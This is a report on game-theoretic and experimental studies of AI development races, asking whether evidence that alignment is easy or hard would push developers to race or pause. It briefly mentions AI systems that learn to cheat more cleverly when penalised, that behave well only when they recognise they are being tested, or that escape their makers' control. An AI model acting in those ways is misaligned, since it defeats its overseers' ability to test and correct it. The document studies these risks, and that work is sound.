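We can add alignment difficulty to Armstrong and colleagues' model by supposing that full precautions reduce a team's speed by *k* units instead of exactly one, with *k* higher when alignment is harder. (This extension and its numbers are again this report's own.) Two bitter rivals with *μ* = 2 who don't know their capabilities will then each choose a safety level of 1/*k*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Teams that don't know which it is act on the average of 1 and take full precautions, so the risk is zero. If they find out, they still take full precautions when alignment is easy, but they cut safety to two-thirds when it is hard, which raises the average risk to one in six. If *k* is equally likely to be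 1 or 3 instead, finding out lowers the average risk from one half to one third.

In this version bad news causes the harm, whereas in case (a) good news did. The difference is that the two rivals in the earlier game could both stop when they learned that building was too dangerous. Here someone always builds, so learning that safety takes a lot of work only gives each team more reason to skip it.

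## What harm could follow from evidence that alignment is easy?

In the two-rival game, good news lowered a single number, *p*, until holding back was no longer in either side's interest. Real good news can affect developers in different ways. A study might show that misaligned systems do less damage than feared, or that safety research is keeping up with capabilities better than expected. A developer could sensibly speed up after the first finding and slow down after the second. Either result might also lead developers to drop precautions, or to trust their methods on systems much stronger than the ones they tested.

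### A smaller danger can end a slowdown

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep AI development to a safe pace without government enforcement. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*, between zero and one, whatever the firms do. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, no disaster can occur. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which can rise as the frontier pulls further ahead. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

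A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability rises. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the changing hazard with an effective hazard *λ*, the constant hazard at which racing forever from the threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the changing hazard.

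| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Only racing |
| Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$ | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that pace together with two that race together. Racing raises their profit growth by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer to race, and neither can keep the other from racing. A firm that breaks away from a tie sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much.

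To find the upper cutoff, suppose the leading firm expects its rival to race forever. Slowing to speed *g* for a while costs the leader $(1-g)\alpha$ in profit growth but avoids the hazard. If the hazard is larger than the lost growth, the leader does better by slowing down, even without cooperation. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.

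In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, so the firms may race or pace. Suppose they are pacing, and new evidence shows that the hazard is only 0.4, less than half what they had believed. Pacing can no longer last, and the firms go from no risk to a race in which the threshold never catches up with them. If that race never ends, a disaster is certain to come eventually.

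The firms are not worse off. They prefer the race, because a disaster costs them only their future profits. The harm falls on everyone else, unlike in the two-rival game, where the same kind of news left both rivals worse off. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses would pace more readily. Disaster is certain in the model because the model has no end date, as real races do, so this certainty is not a forecast.

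In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can try to protect the slowdown by threatening to race forever if the other breaks it. Where the hazard is low enough to make that threat credible, the slowdown can last if and only if both firms earn at least as much from it as from a joint race. So the threat can stop a firm from cheating on a slowdown that both still want, but it can't preserve one that good news about alignment has made unattractive to both.

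### Two meanings of "easy"

"Alignment is easy" can mean that the hazard is low, so systems running ahead of safety research seldom cause a disaster. It can also mean that *g* is high, so safety research advances nearly as fast as capabilities could. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lower hazard favours racing, while faster safety progress favours pacing.

The result for safety progress is less obvious, because faster safety research also makes racing safer. But it also means that firms give up less growth by pacing, since the threshold they follow moves faster, and in the model this effect is stronger. With a constant hazard, which strategy can last depends only on the ratio $\lambda/(1-g)$. Only racing can last when the ratio is below $\alpha-\beta$, and only pacing can last when it is above $\alpha$. With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before, those limits are 1 and 2.

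| Evidence | *g* | *λ* | $\lambda/(1-g)$ | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Racing or pacing |
| The danger is smaller | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Only racing |
| Safety research is faster | 0.75 | 0.9 | 3.6 | Only pacing |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.8 | Racing or pacing |

In the last row, the hazard and the speed that firms give up by pacing both halve, and nothing changes. Someone who hears only that "alignment looks easier" cannot tell which row applies. An incident in which a misaligned model did little damage is mostly evidence about the hazard. An oversight method that keeps working on successive models is mostly evidence about the speed of safety research, though it may also be evidence about the hazard. Fast safety research helps only up to a point. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a race can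 remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as full-speed development.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, frames the question as how much a month of delay is worth. Gan models three competing laboratories from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for them jointly would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as illustrative inputs.

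The 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce that total by 0.083. Without a prize for finishing first, each laboratory would accept the delay if it reduced the total by more than about 0.0075. This threshold reflects the laboratory's impatience and its counting only its own share of the danger. The laboratories don't slow down because they are competing to finish first.

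Evidence that alignment is easy narrows the gap between those two figures. Gan finds that if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing speed, however little the laboratories care about winning. This is probably because a month of delay would then lower that chance by no more than about 0.0075, so the laboratories would go at least as fast as the assumed speed even with no prize for winning. Measures that weaken competition would therefore not slow them. A binding rule still could, but there would be much less danger for it to remove.

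### Why good news makes secrecy matter more

Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed lag. A firm that quietly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices. Whatever the lag, pacing fails below the lower cutoff and survives above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough.

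How short the lag must be depends on the hazard. In the same illustration, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to multiply its profit roughly sevenfold if its rival stands still. If the hazard turns out to be 0.6, the longest tolerable lag falls to about 0.09. So a finding that lowers the estimated hazard by a third cuts the longest period of secrecy that pacing can survive to about a seventh.

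This is a practical reason to pair reassuring results with more openness about what developers are building. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms, which would shorten or remove the lag. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also supports openness, using a different set-up in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm gets only very noisy signals of the other's progress, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time to stop too, and both may race until disaster. With perfect transparency, racing to disaster is never a stable outcome.

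### Do people drop precautions when a danger shrinks?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a hazard has become smaller, or seems to have. For example, a driver might speed up because the council has gritted the road. It differs from moral hazard, where someone takes more risk because another person will bear the cost.

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) work out when risk compensation would undo an improvement in safety. Two states race to deploy a powerful technology first. Each state's knowledge of it grows by chance through three levels, and a state at the third can deploy without danger. Before that, a state can wait or deploy the strongest version it can build, and at the second level it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely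 to cause a disaster that harms both states. In one illustration, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster at each attempt, and the strongest version's risk varies.

When the strongest version's risk is above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is behind the other, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind still holds off, but both use the strongest version once they are level. Below 17%, both use the strongest version they have at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes the contest as a whole more dangerous, even though the strongest version is safer. Cutting the risk much further makes the contest safer again, because the states are already using the strongest version and cannot become less cautious.

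Stafford and colleagues study real improvements in safety, but learning that the technology was safer all along affects the same choice, because states respond to the risk they believe in. Suppose two states are both at the second stage of knowledge and think the strongest version carries a 25% risk. They use the weaker one, and the model's formulas give about a 9% chance that their contest ends in disaster. If they learn that the true risk is 16%, both switch to the strongest version, the chance of disaster rises to about 17%, and both are worse off by their own measure.

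If the true risk had been 6%, learning it would have lowered the chance of disaster from about 9% to about 6%. The strongest version usually decides the contest on the first attempt, while the weaker one often fails, and both states then try again. So in this example, accurate good news does harm when the true risk is between about 8% and 20%, and helps when it is lower.

The harm also depends on how bitter the rivalry is. Bitter rivals will use the strongest version at risks that would make milder rivals hold back, so they have less caution to lose. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the claim to competitors who are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. This fits the two-rival game, where good news did harm only if the rivals would otherwise have paused.

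Evidence that alignment is easy could also weaken one reason to hurry, the fear of a rival's mistakes. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state may deploy early because winning stops a more reckless rival from causing a disaster first. A developer who expects others to build AI carelessly can reason the same way, but would have less reason to if carelessness were less dangerous. However, Stafford and colleagues also examined a version in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so no state needs to pre-empt another's mistakes. Safety improvements could still raise the overall risk in that version, which shows that the desire to win is enough to produce the effect.

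People who are less worried also point out that developers will use precautions that take little time or money. The variant of Armstrong and colleagues' race described earlier supports this, since even bitter rivals took full precautions when safety slowed them only a little. Methods such as RLHF also make products better, so companies adopt them for commercial reasons. This argument is strong for problems that customers notice, but weaker for hidden flaws that don't affect sales. It also depends on what developers learn, since one who learns that misalignment is easy to prevent will probably take the precautions, but one who learns that it is rare may not bother. Precautions may also not be enough if development continues at full speed. In Gan's scenario, making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75.0%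 to 53.6%.

All of this assumes that people in a race respond closely to the size of the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested that assumption with 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development paid more immediately and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one. It also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

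Before running the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that players facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely. But the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% behaved almost identically. The group with a 10% maximum differed more from the other two, but from the second round on the difference was not statistically significant. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest analyses. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. These last two results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance.

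This is mostly a null result for risk compensation, and it suggests that a modest piece of good news might change behaviour less than the theory predicts. It is not a direct test, because the risk fell on the individual player and not on both, and each group knew its maximum from the start, so nobody received good news halfway through. The effect of the opponent's behaviour also suggests that if a reassuring finding persuades just one laboratory to cut corners, the others may copy it, even if the finding did not persuade them.

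Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model competition between AI firms in a working paper that the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) announced in June. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development leads its competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm that comes to think alignment is easy has less reason to make or keep such a commitment, and if it abandons the commitment, its rivals lose their reason to slow down. But in some circumstances in the model, firms keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Good news about alignment would not make those firms abandon restraint, because they are already racing.

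### When success on present models misleads

The evidence can also mislead developers, who may read success on today's models as success on much stronger ones and find a long run of successes far more convincing than it is. Suppose a safety method would pass its tests on a new model 95% of the time if alignment is easy, and 76% of the time if it is hard, because today's models are mostly too weak to show the hard problems. After one pass, someone who started at 50% should be about 56% confident that alignment is easy. Ten passes on ten successive models would raise that to about 90% if the passes were independent evidence. But if the hard problems appear only above a level of capability that none of the ten models has reached, all ten passes have the same cause, and confidence should stay near 56%.

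The AI researcher Nora Belrose made one of the fullest cases for optimism in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose argued that GPT-4 was already about as aligned as one could imagine, apart from "jailbreaks", in which users trick a model into harmful answers. Belrose considered these a different kind of failure. Belrose also pointed to how much control researchers have over training. Most children grow up reasonably kind even though nobody can see or edit what goes on inside their brains, whereas researchers can read and change every number in a neural network. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts all of those numbers to improve whatever the trainers reward. Belrose concluded that a model is very unlikely to carry a secret murder plot through training, because such a plot does nothing to earn good ratings and training favours the simplest solution that performs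 well.

Critics said that training may only teach a model to play a nicer character, without the model internalising the goals. Belrose replied that internalising a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how neural networks generalise, which researchers can study. This clarifies the dispute but doesn't settle it. The new situations that matter most involve systems far more capable than any that researchers have studied, and good generalisation in weaker systems is only indirect evidence about them. Training also acts on behaviour that the ratings reflect. Christiano pointed out that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, which shows how trainers can accidentally reward concealment.

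*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* presents the same worry as a story. The title refers to Chris Olah's graph of how hard alignment might be, on which the steam engine marks one of the easier possibilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had written that he did not expect developers to fail if they only need to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. The essay's writer disagrees, and imagines a leading developer that aligns a model nearly powerful enough to be dangerous. The developer finds and fixes the model's faults, is satisfied, and builds a superintelligence with the same methods. The methods fail for reasons that a little tinkering would fix, but the new system passes the tests that exposed its predecessor's faults, and nobody gets the chance to correct it.

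The writer compares this with Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, about seventy years after the first commercial steam pump. He left out brakes, which no pump had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall, but an engineer can survive that kind of mistake and try again.

Several readers thought the essay had changed the meaning of "easy". They took Olah's easy worlds to be those where something like current methods keeps working as AI becomes more capable, so a world where those methods fail at the last step is a harder one by definition. One reader argued that developers train many smaller models before each larger one, and that the possibility of a new problem at any step does not make one likely. Another thought the graph measured total effort, which is a poor guide to how many attempts developers get. These are fair criticisms of the title and of the writer's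 claim that disaster would be likely. They matter less to a developer whose methods have worked so far, because it cannot tell from that record alone whether it is in an easy world or in one that looks the same until the last step.

### Failing at a problem that can be solved

The essay also describes a simpler failure, in which a developer knows how to align a superintelligence but builds it before doing the work. Alignment takes time, and the developer fears that a competitor will get there first, or its chief executive wants the power. The writer's estimate, which they call off the cuff, is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

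Evidence that alignment is easy can make this failure more likely by encouraging rivals to race and by making the unfinished work look like a formality. In the two-rival game, *p* was 2% if alignment was easy, but that figure holds only if the makers do the easy work. If the news leads them to skip some of it, *p* goes up. If it reached 10%, it would be back at the threshold where a shared pause becomes stable, but the rivals would still believe it was 2%.

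### What delay costs

If good news about alignment removes restraint, whether that is harmful depends on whether the restraint was useful. Belrose thinks a pause would do mostly harm. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, Belrose argues, so alignment depends on testing ideas on real models and correcting mistakes, and a pause would limit researchers to existing models. As evidence, Belrose says that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general system to study and achieved little with theory and toy experiments. Belrose also considers alignment and capabilities research nearly inseparable.

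Hardware would keep improving during a pause. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, and the sudden jump in capability would leave little time to find and fix mistakes. Belrose also expects research to move to countries with looser rules, since a pause probably wouldn't bind every government.

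These arguments count more against stopping than against slowing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that slow down still build stronger models, so researchers keep getting new ones to test. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the safety threshold rises by itself while firms wait, and in Gan's calibration safety knowledge likewise builds up each month at any given level of safety spending. But if Belrose is right that alignment research advances mainly by working on stronger models, waiting would raise the threshold slowly or not at all. In Gan's equations, a month of delay lets safety knowledge accumulate, but it also adds a month of exposure to dangerous models already in use. If those models are the only source of danger, and that danger doesn't grow with capability, going slower raises the total risk.

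A finding that ends a pause is harmful if the pause was allowing useful safety research, and may be beneficial if the pause was only delaying the lessons. But Belrose's argument doesn't support a race, because Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment lies in sudden jumps in capability, which leave no time for correction. A race set off by good news could produce such a jump.

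### Telling true reassurance from false

A reassuring result is the strongest evidence that alignment is easy when that result would be unlikely if alignment were hard. Researchers can check this by training a hidden flaw into a model and seeing whether their usual tests find it. If the tests miss the planted flaw, a clean result on an ordinary model is weak evidence that it is aligned. It also helps to write down what each view predicts beforehand, as the forum writer proposed, so that people don't count a result both views predicted as evidence for only one of them.

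The steam engine story suggests a more demanding test. Developers usually adjust their methods for each new model, so a record of well-behaved models may show only that developers fixed every fault in time. A developer could instead apply its existing methods unchanged to a clearly more capable model and count the failures before fixing any. Several successes in a row would be evidence that the methods carry over, at least across similar jumps in capability. They would be much weaker evidence about a larger jump, or about the first system able to recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

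The amount of work behind a result also matters. If a model behaves well after months of careful oversight, that shows such oversight can be enough, but it doesn't support doing less. Greenblatt's remark about basic oversight doing well with little effort describes a more reassuring result, because it suggests some room for haste. A developer that publishes good news could state how much effort it took, and whether the evidence concerns the damage misaligned systems do or how fast safety research is catching up. Without those details, a rival could treat a result that supports pacing as a reason to race.

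## What harm could follow from evidence that alignment is hard?

In the two-rival game, news that alignment is hard could stop a race but could not start one. That result depends on both sides judging the danger the same way and pausing whenever a shared pause is stable. Real developers may do neither. A company that learns how easily powerful AI could escape its makers' control might decide that it had better build the AI itself, or release its product before regulators react. Its researchers might conclude that nothing they do will matter.

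### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

It seems natural that a big enough disaster would restrain everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails when the disaster strikes everyone, whoever causes it. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy AGI. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. Its AI is aligned with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. An aligned AI is worth *V* to the leader and, if the winner takes everything, nothing to the follower. If the AI is misaligned, both states lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

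$$\text{leader}=\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad \text{follower}=-(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever *V* is above $I/\pi$, however large *D* is. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the fear of destruction counts only against striking.

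The leader's payoff from deploying is above zero only if *V* exceeds $(I+(1-\pi)D)/\pi$. When *V* lies between the two thresholds, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". The table below shows how bad news widens it, using the stakes from the two-rival game (*D* = 90 and a prize of 10) and a deployment cost of 1. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Tan.

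| Chance of misalignment | Leading beats following if the prize is above | Deploying is worthwhile in itself if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 38% | 1.6 | 56.8 |

A prize of 10 exceeds both thresholds at 2% but only the first at 38%, so at 38% each state still hurries to deploy but expects to be worse off as a result.

In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe (*D*) drops out of a state's comparison between leading and following, but *π*, which sets the chance of catastrophe, does not. Evidence about alignment difficulty is mostly evidence about *π*, so bad news does deter states from trying to lead, though weakly. With a cost of 1 and a prize of 10, a state stops wanting to lead only when the chance of alignment falls below 10%. Bad news would deter states more if the AI were more expensive or less valuable.

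The same cancellation occurs in the two-rival game. If the rival is sure to race, racing is better than pausing by $10(1-p)$, which is 9.8 when *p* is 2%, 6.2 when it is 38%, and still 1 when it is 90%. This difference is never negative, and it does not depend on the 90 that measures the catastrophe.

### Whether each side expects the other to race

Tan compares deploying first with watching someone else deploy first, but leaves out the case where nobody deploys. In the two-rival game, a side that breaks a shared pause has an expected payoff of $10-100p$, which is −28 when *p* is 38%. The finding therefore gives a strong reason not to race against a rival who is holding back, even though it barely weakens the case for racing against a determined one.

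Tan makes much the same distinction. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which large risks make cooperation stable, describes countries that can still choose whether to start racing. Tan's players are already in a race, and each takes the other's acceleration as given. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), gives some support to both views. Root models the United States and China in a series of games. The simplest ends in mutual sabotage, and adding destabilising new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. But adding cumulative existential risk, including the risk of misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

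The disagreement is about what each side expects of the other. Tan points out that the American and Chinese efforts sped up in 2024 and 2025 as researchers were warning of the danger, which is what the model predicts. But the same thing would have happened if the leaders had not believed the researchers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes one's opponent more likely to race. If that is right, a government that reads bad news about alignment and rushes because it assumes its rival will may cause the race it feared.

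The threshold also depends on how much the players want to win. The 10% threshold in the two-rival game assumes that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* objected that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who wants to win as much as they fear catastrophe would have a threshold of 50%. For two such leaders, a finding that *p* is 38% would leave the race a prisoner's dilemma, and neither could rely on the other to pause.

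### What a broken pause would cost

If bad news puts *p* at 38% and both sides race, each has an expected payoff of −34.2. The news causes all of that loss if they would otherwise have paused, and none of it if they would have raced anyway. Suppose rivals who are pausing think there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, and that bad news has a one-in-ten chance of breaking their pause. Before the evidence arrives, that possibility lowers each side's expected payoff by about 1.7, nearly twice the expected loss from good news in case (a).

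A higher *p* does not break a pause by itself, because it lowers the confidence a side needs in its rival's restraint. The danger comes when each side thinks the bad news applies mainly to the other. Tan calls the resulting motive the "saviour premium" and cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have justified taking part in the race by a belief in their own superior safety. In Tan's equations, the advantage of leading over following becomes

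$$\pi_{\text{self}}V-I+D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

The risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out, and now adds to the incentive to race. Suppose a state gives itself an 80% chance of aligning its AI and its rival a 62% chance. With the same numbers as before, the prize is worth 7 to the state after costs, and keeping the rival from deploying is worth another 16.2.

The same belief changes how much trust a pause needs in the two-rival game.

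| What each side concludes | Own *p* | Rival's *p* | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Alignment is hard for everyone | 38% | 38% | 18% |
| Alignment is hard, but we can manage it | 20% | 38% | 60% |

In the last row, a side still loses by breaking a pause it trusts the rival to keep. But joining a race the rival has started is now worth 15.2 more than standing aside, up from 6.2, so small doubts about the rival matter more. If each side were 50% confident that the other would pause, both would pause before the finding and race after it. If each was wrong to think it was safer than the other, both would get the −34.2.

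This effect should be largest when alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is easy, a careless rival will probably succeed too, and if it is impossible, even a careful developer will fail. The most dangerous findings would be those that place alignment in the middle of the ten-level scale, where a developer can plausibly believe that its own methods are good enough and everyone else's are not.

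Fear of a rival's AI could also lead to an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but they give reasons to doubt this would happen over AI. The leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that this disbelief also leads states to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control. Convincing evidence that alignment is hard would remove some of the disbelief. A government that expected its rival's AI to escape would have a reason to strike the rival's data centres even if it didn't care who won. Rendall and colleagues think states would be most willing to risk an attack if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

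### Can a small disaster or a new rule change the incentives?

Some researchers hope that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", will make developers more cautious. Tan's examples include a trading program that sets off a financial crash and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid. Tan predicts that such an event could speed up a race between developers who each think they are the safer one. Tan also predicts that it would do little by itself, because it would mainly raise estimates of *D*, which cancels. This last prediction is probably too strong, because such a disaster would also be evidence about how often alignment fails, which does affect the decision. But as the first table shows, the effect could be small.

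Tan thinks a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. One way is a private liability that falls only on the state or company that deploys. It would have to put up the money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification, since nobody could collect after an extinction. Because the follower doesn't face this charge, it no longer cancels. The threshold for leading becomes

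$$\frac{I+(1-\pi)D_{\text{private}}}{\pi}.$$

With a liability of 20, less than a quarter of the catastrophe's cost to each side, the threshold is 1.4 when the chance of misalignment is 2% and 13.9 when it is 38%. A developer with a prize of 10 would then deploy after good news and hold back after bad news, as one would want. Tan accepts that nobody could post the liability of twice *D* needed to make competitors as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses, and that a leader might forfeit any sum to win total dominance.

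The other way is to share the prize, for example through a treaty that redistributes the profits from AGI. If the loser gets half, neither side gains by being first, and the suicide region disappears. With the same numbers, the loser's share needed to match the planner's caution is 39% when the chance of misalignment is 2% and 49% when it is 38%. An agreement written when misalignment seems unlikely may therefore share too little if later evidence shows that alignment is hard.

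Monitoring rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. Tan finds that proof that a rival is years away lets the leader slow down and work on safety. But near the end of the race, proof that a rival is about to deploy may push the state that is behind to release an unsafe system first.

### The least careful competitor sets the pace

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies how tightly competitors restrict a technology they all already have. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but if anyone loosens them past some unknown point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Only the loosest player's choice affects the danger, so a player who is stricter than the others gives up some chance of winning and gains no safety. All players therefore choose the same restrictions in any stable outcome where none of them randomizes. How strict these restrictions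 can be depends only on the player who most wants to win.

A complete lack of restraint is always a stable outcome in this model, because nobody gains by being the only careful player. Polborn mentions Hirshleifer's hopeful argument that players in games like this will settle on the best stable outcome. If players move one after another, only the best stable outcome remains, so a visible first move towards caution could be valuable.

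For any stricter level to last, the danger has to rise steeply enough at that point. With *N* players, each 1% of further loosening must reduce the chance of survival by at least

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{w}{1+w/N}\cdot\alpha$$

per cent. Here *w* is how good winning is, relative to how bad the catastrophe is, for the most eager player, and *α* is how much a stronger technology improves the chance of winning. For two players with *w* = 1/9, the two-rival game's ratio, and an *α* of 1, the figure is about 0.026%. If one of them wants to win as much as it fears the catastrophe, the figure is about 0.17%, more than six times higher. A technological edge that is ten times as decisive multiplies either figure by ten.

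Evidence that each relaxation of safeguards adds a lot of danger helps to keep restrictions in place. But if the evidence shows that the danger is high whatever anyone does, players have no reason to keep the restrictions. Polborn assumes that all players have the same beliefs about the danger, but the logic suggests that a warning that convinces everyone except the most reckless competitor would change little.

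In one historical case, bad news restrained a competitor that had no agreement with its rival. Polborn recalls that German physicists shared the fear of a runaway reaction that Teller raised in the American bomb project. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not firmly assure him that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that such worries contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. Speer's account is a memoir, and Germany had other reasons to doubt the project. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He then said he would stop if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and work continued. Polborn considers that precision a fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether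 the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb later released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated.

Firms may also keep racing to build AGI after they stop expecting to benefit from it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Below a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for them. Above it, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy that if a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it competes, the firm may as well compete and hope to win. Evidence that alignment is hard lowers the expected value of reaching AGI, so it would presumably also lower the critical number. Firms that had been racing because they expected to benefit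 could then keep racing because dropping out would not protect them from a catastrophe.

That would change which policies work. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. According to the Harris School's account, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms. A government that responds to evidence that alignment is hard by giving every laboratory more funding might therefore reduce the danger in a small industry and increase it in a crowded one.

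The two models differ on whether more competitors increase the danger. In Polborn's earlier model, two rivals are the most dangerous number if they value winning much less than survival, because a small edge is less likely to decide a contest among many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms mean more risk, because the industry moves its fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. The later model seems closer to how AI companies work, because speed and safety compete for the same resources, while restraint carries no direct penalty in Polborn's.

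*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how competition can also delay deployment. The advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. But firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiment. Bad news about alignment could strengthen this motive to wait by making the rival's experience more informative. This would slow developers facing failures that the rest of the industry can survive, but it would not help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it.

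### How people behave when the risk is higher

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, which found little risk compensation, can also be read as a test of how players respond to bad news, because the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% behaved alike. The winner got 100 points, split in a tie. In each round, players who developed safely also earned 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while players who developed unsafely earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. A player who suffered a setback lost everything. The table gives the approximate expected points for players who make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, the average length.

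| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 60% and 90%, these choices form a stag hunt, where both players do best if both choose safety. But participants often chose unsafe development even at 90%, where two unsafe players could expect to keep about an eighth of what two safe players would. Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed strategies that copy the rival's previous move. Starting safe and then copying is the only stable strategy at 90%, while at 10% and 60% the stable strategies start unsafe.

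The experiment supports the claim that higher risk may fail to deter people from unsafe development. It does not support the stronger claim that higher risk makes people more reckless. If anything, the groups with higher maximum risks chose unsafe development slightly less often than the 10% group. Players' unsafe choices were also linked to their rivals' previous unsafe choices, which is consistent with the models' emphasis on expectations.

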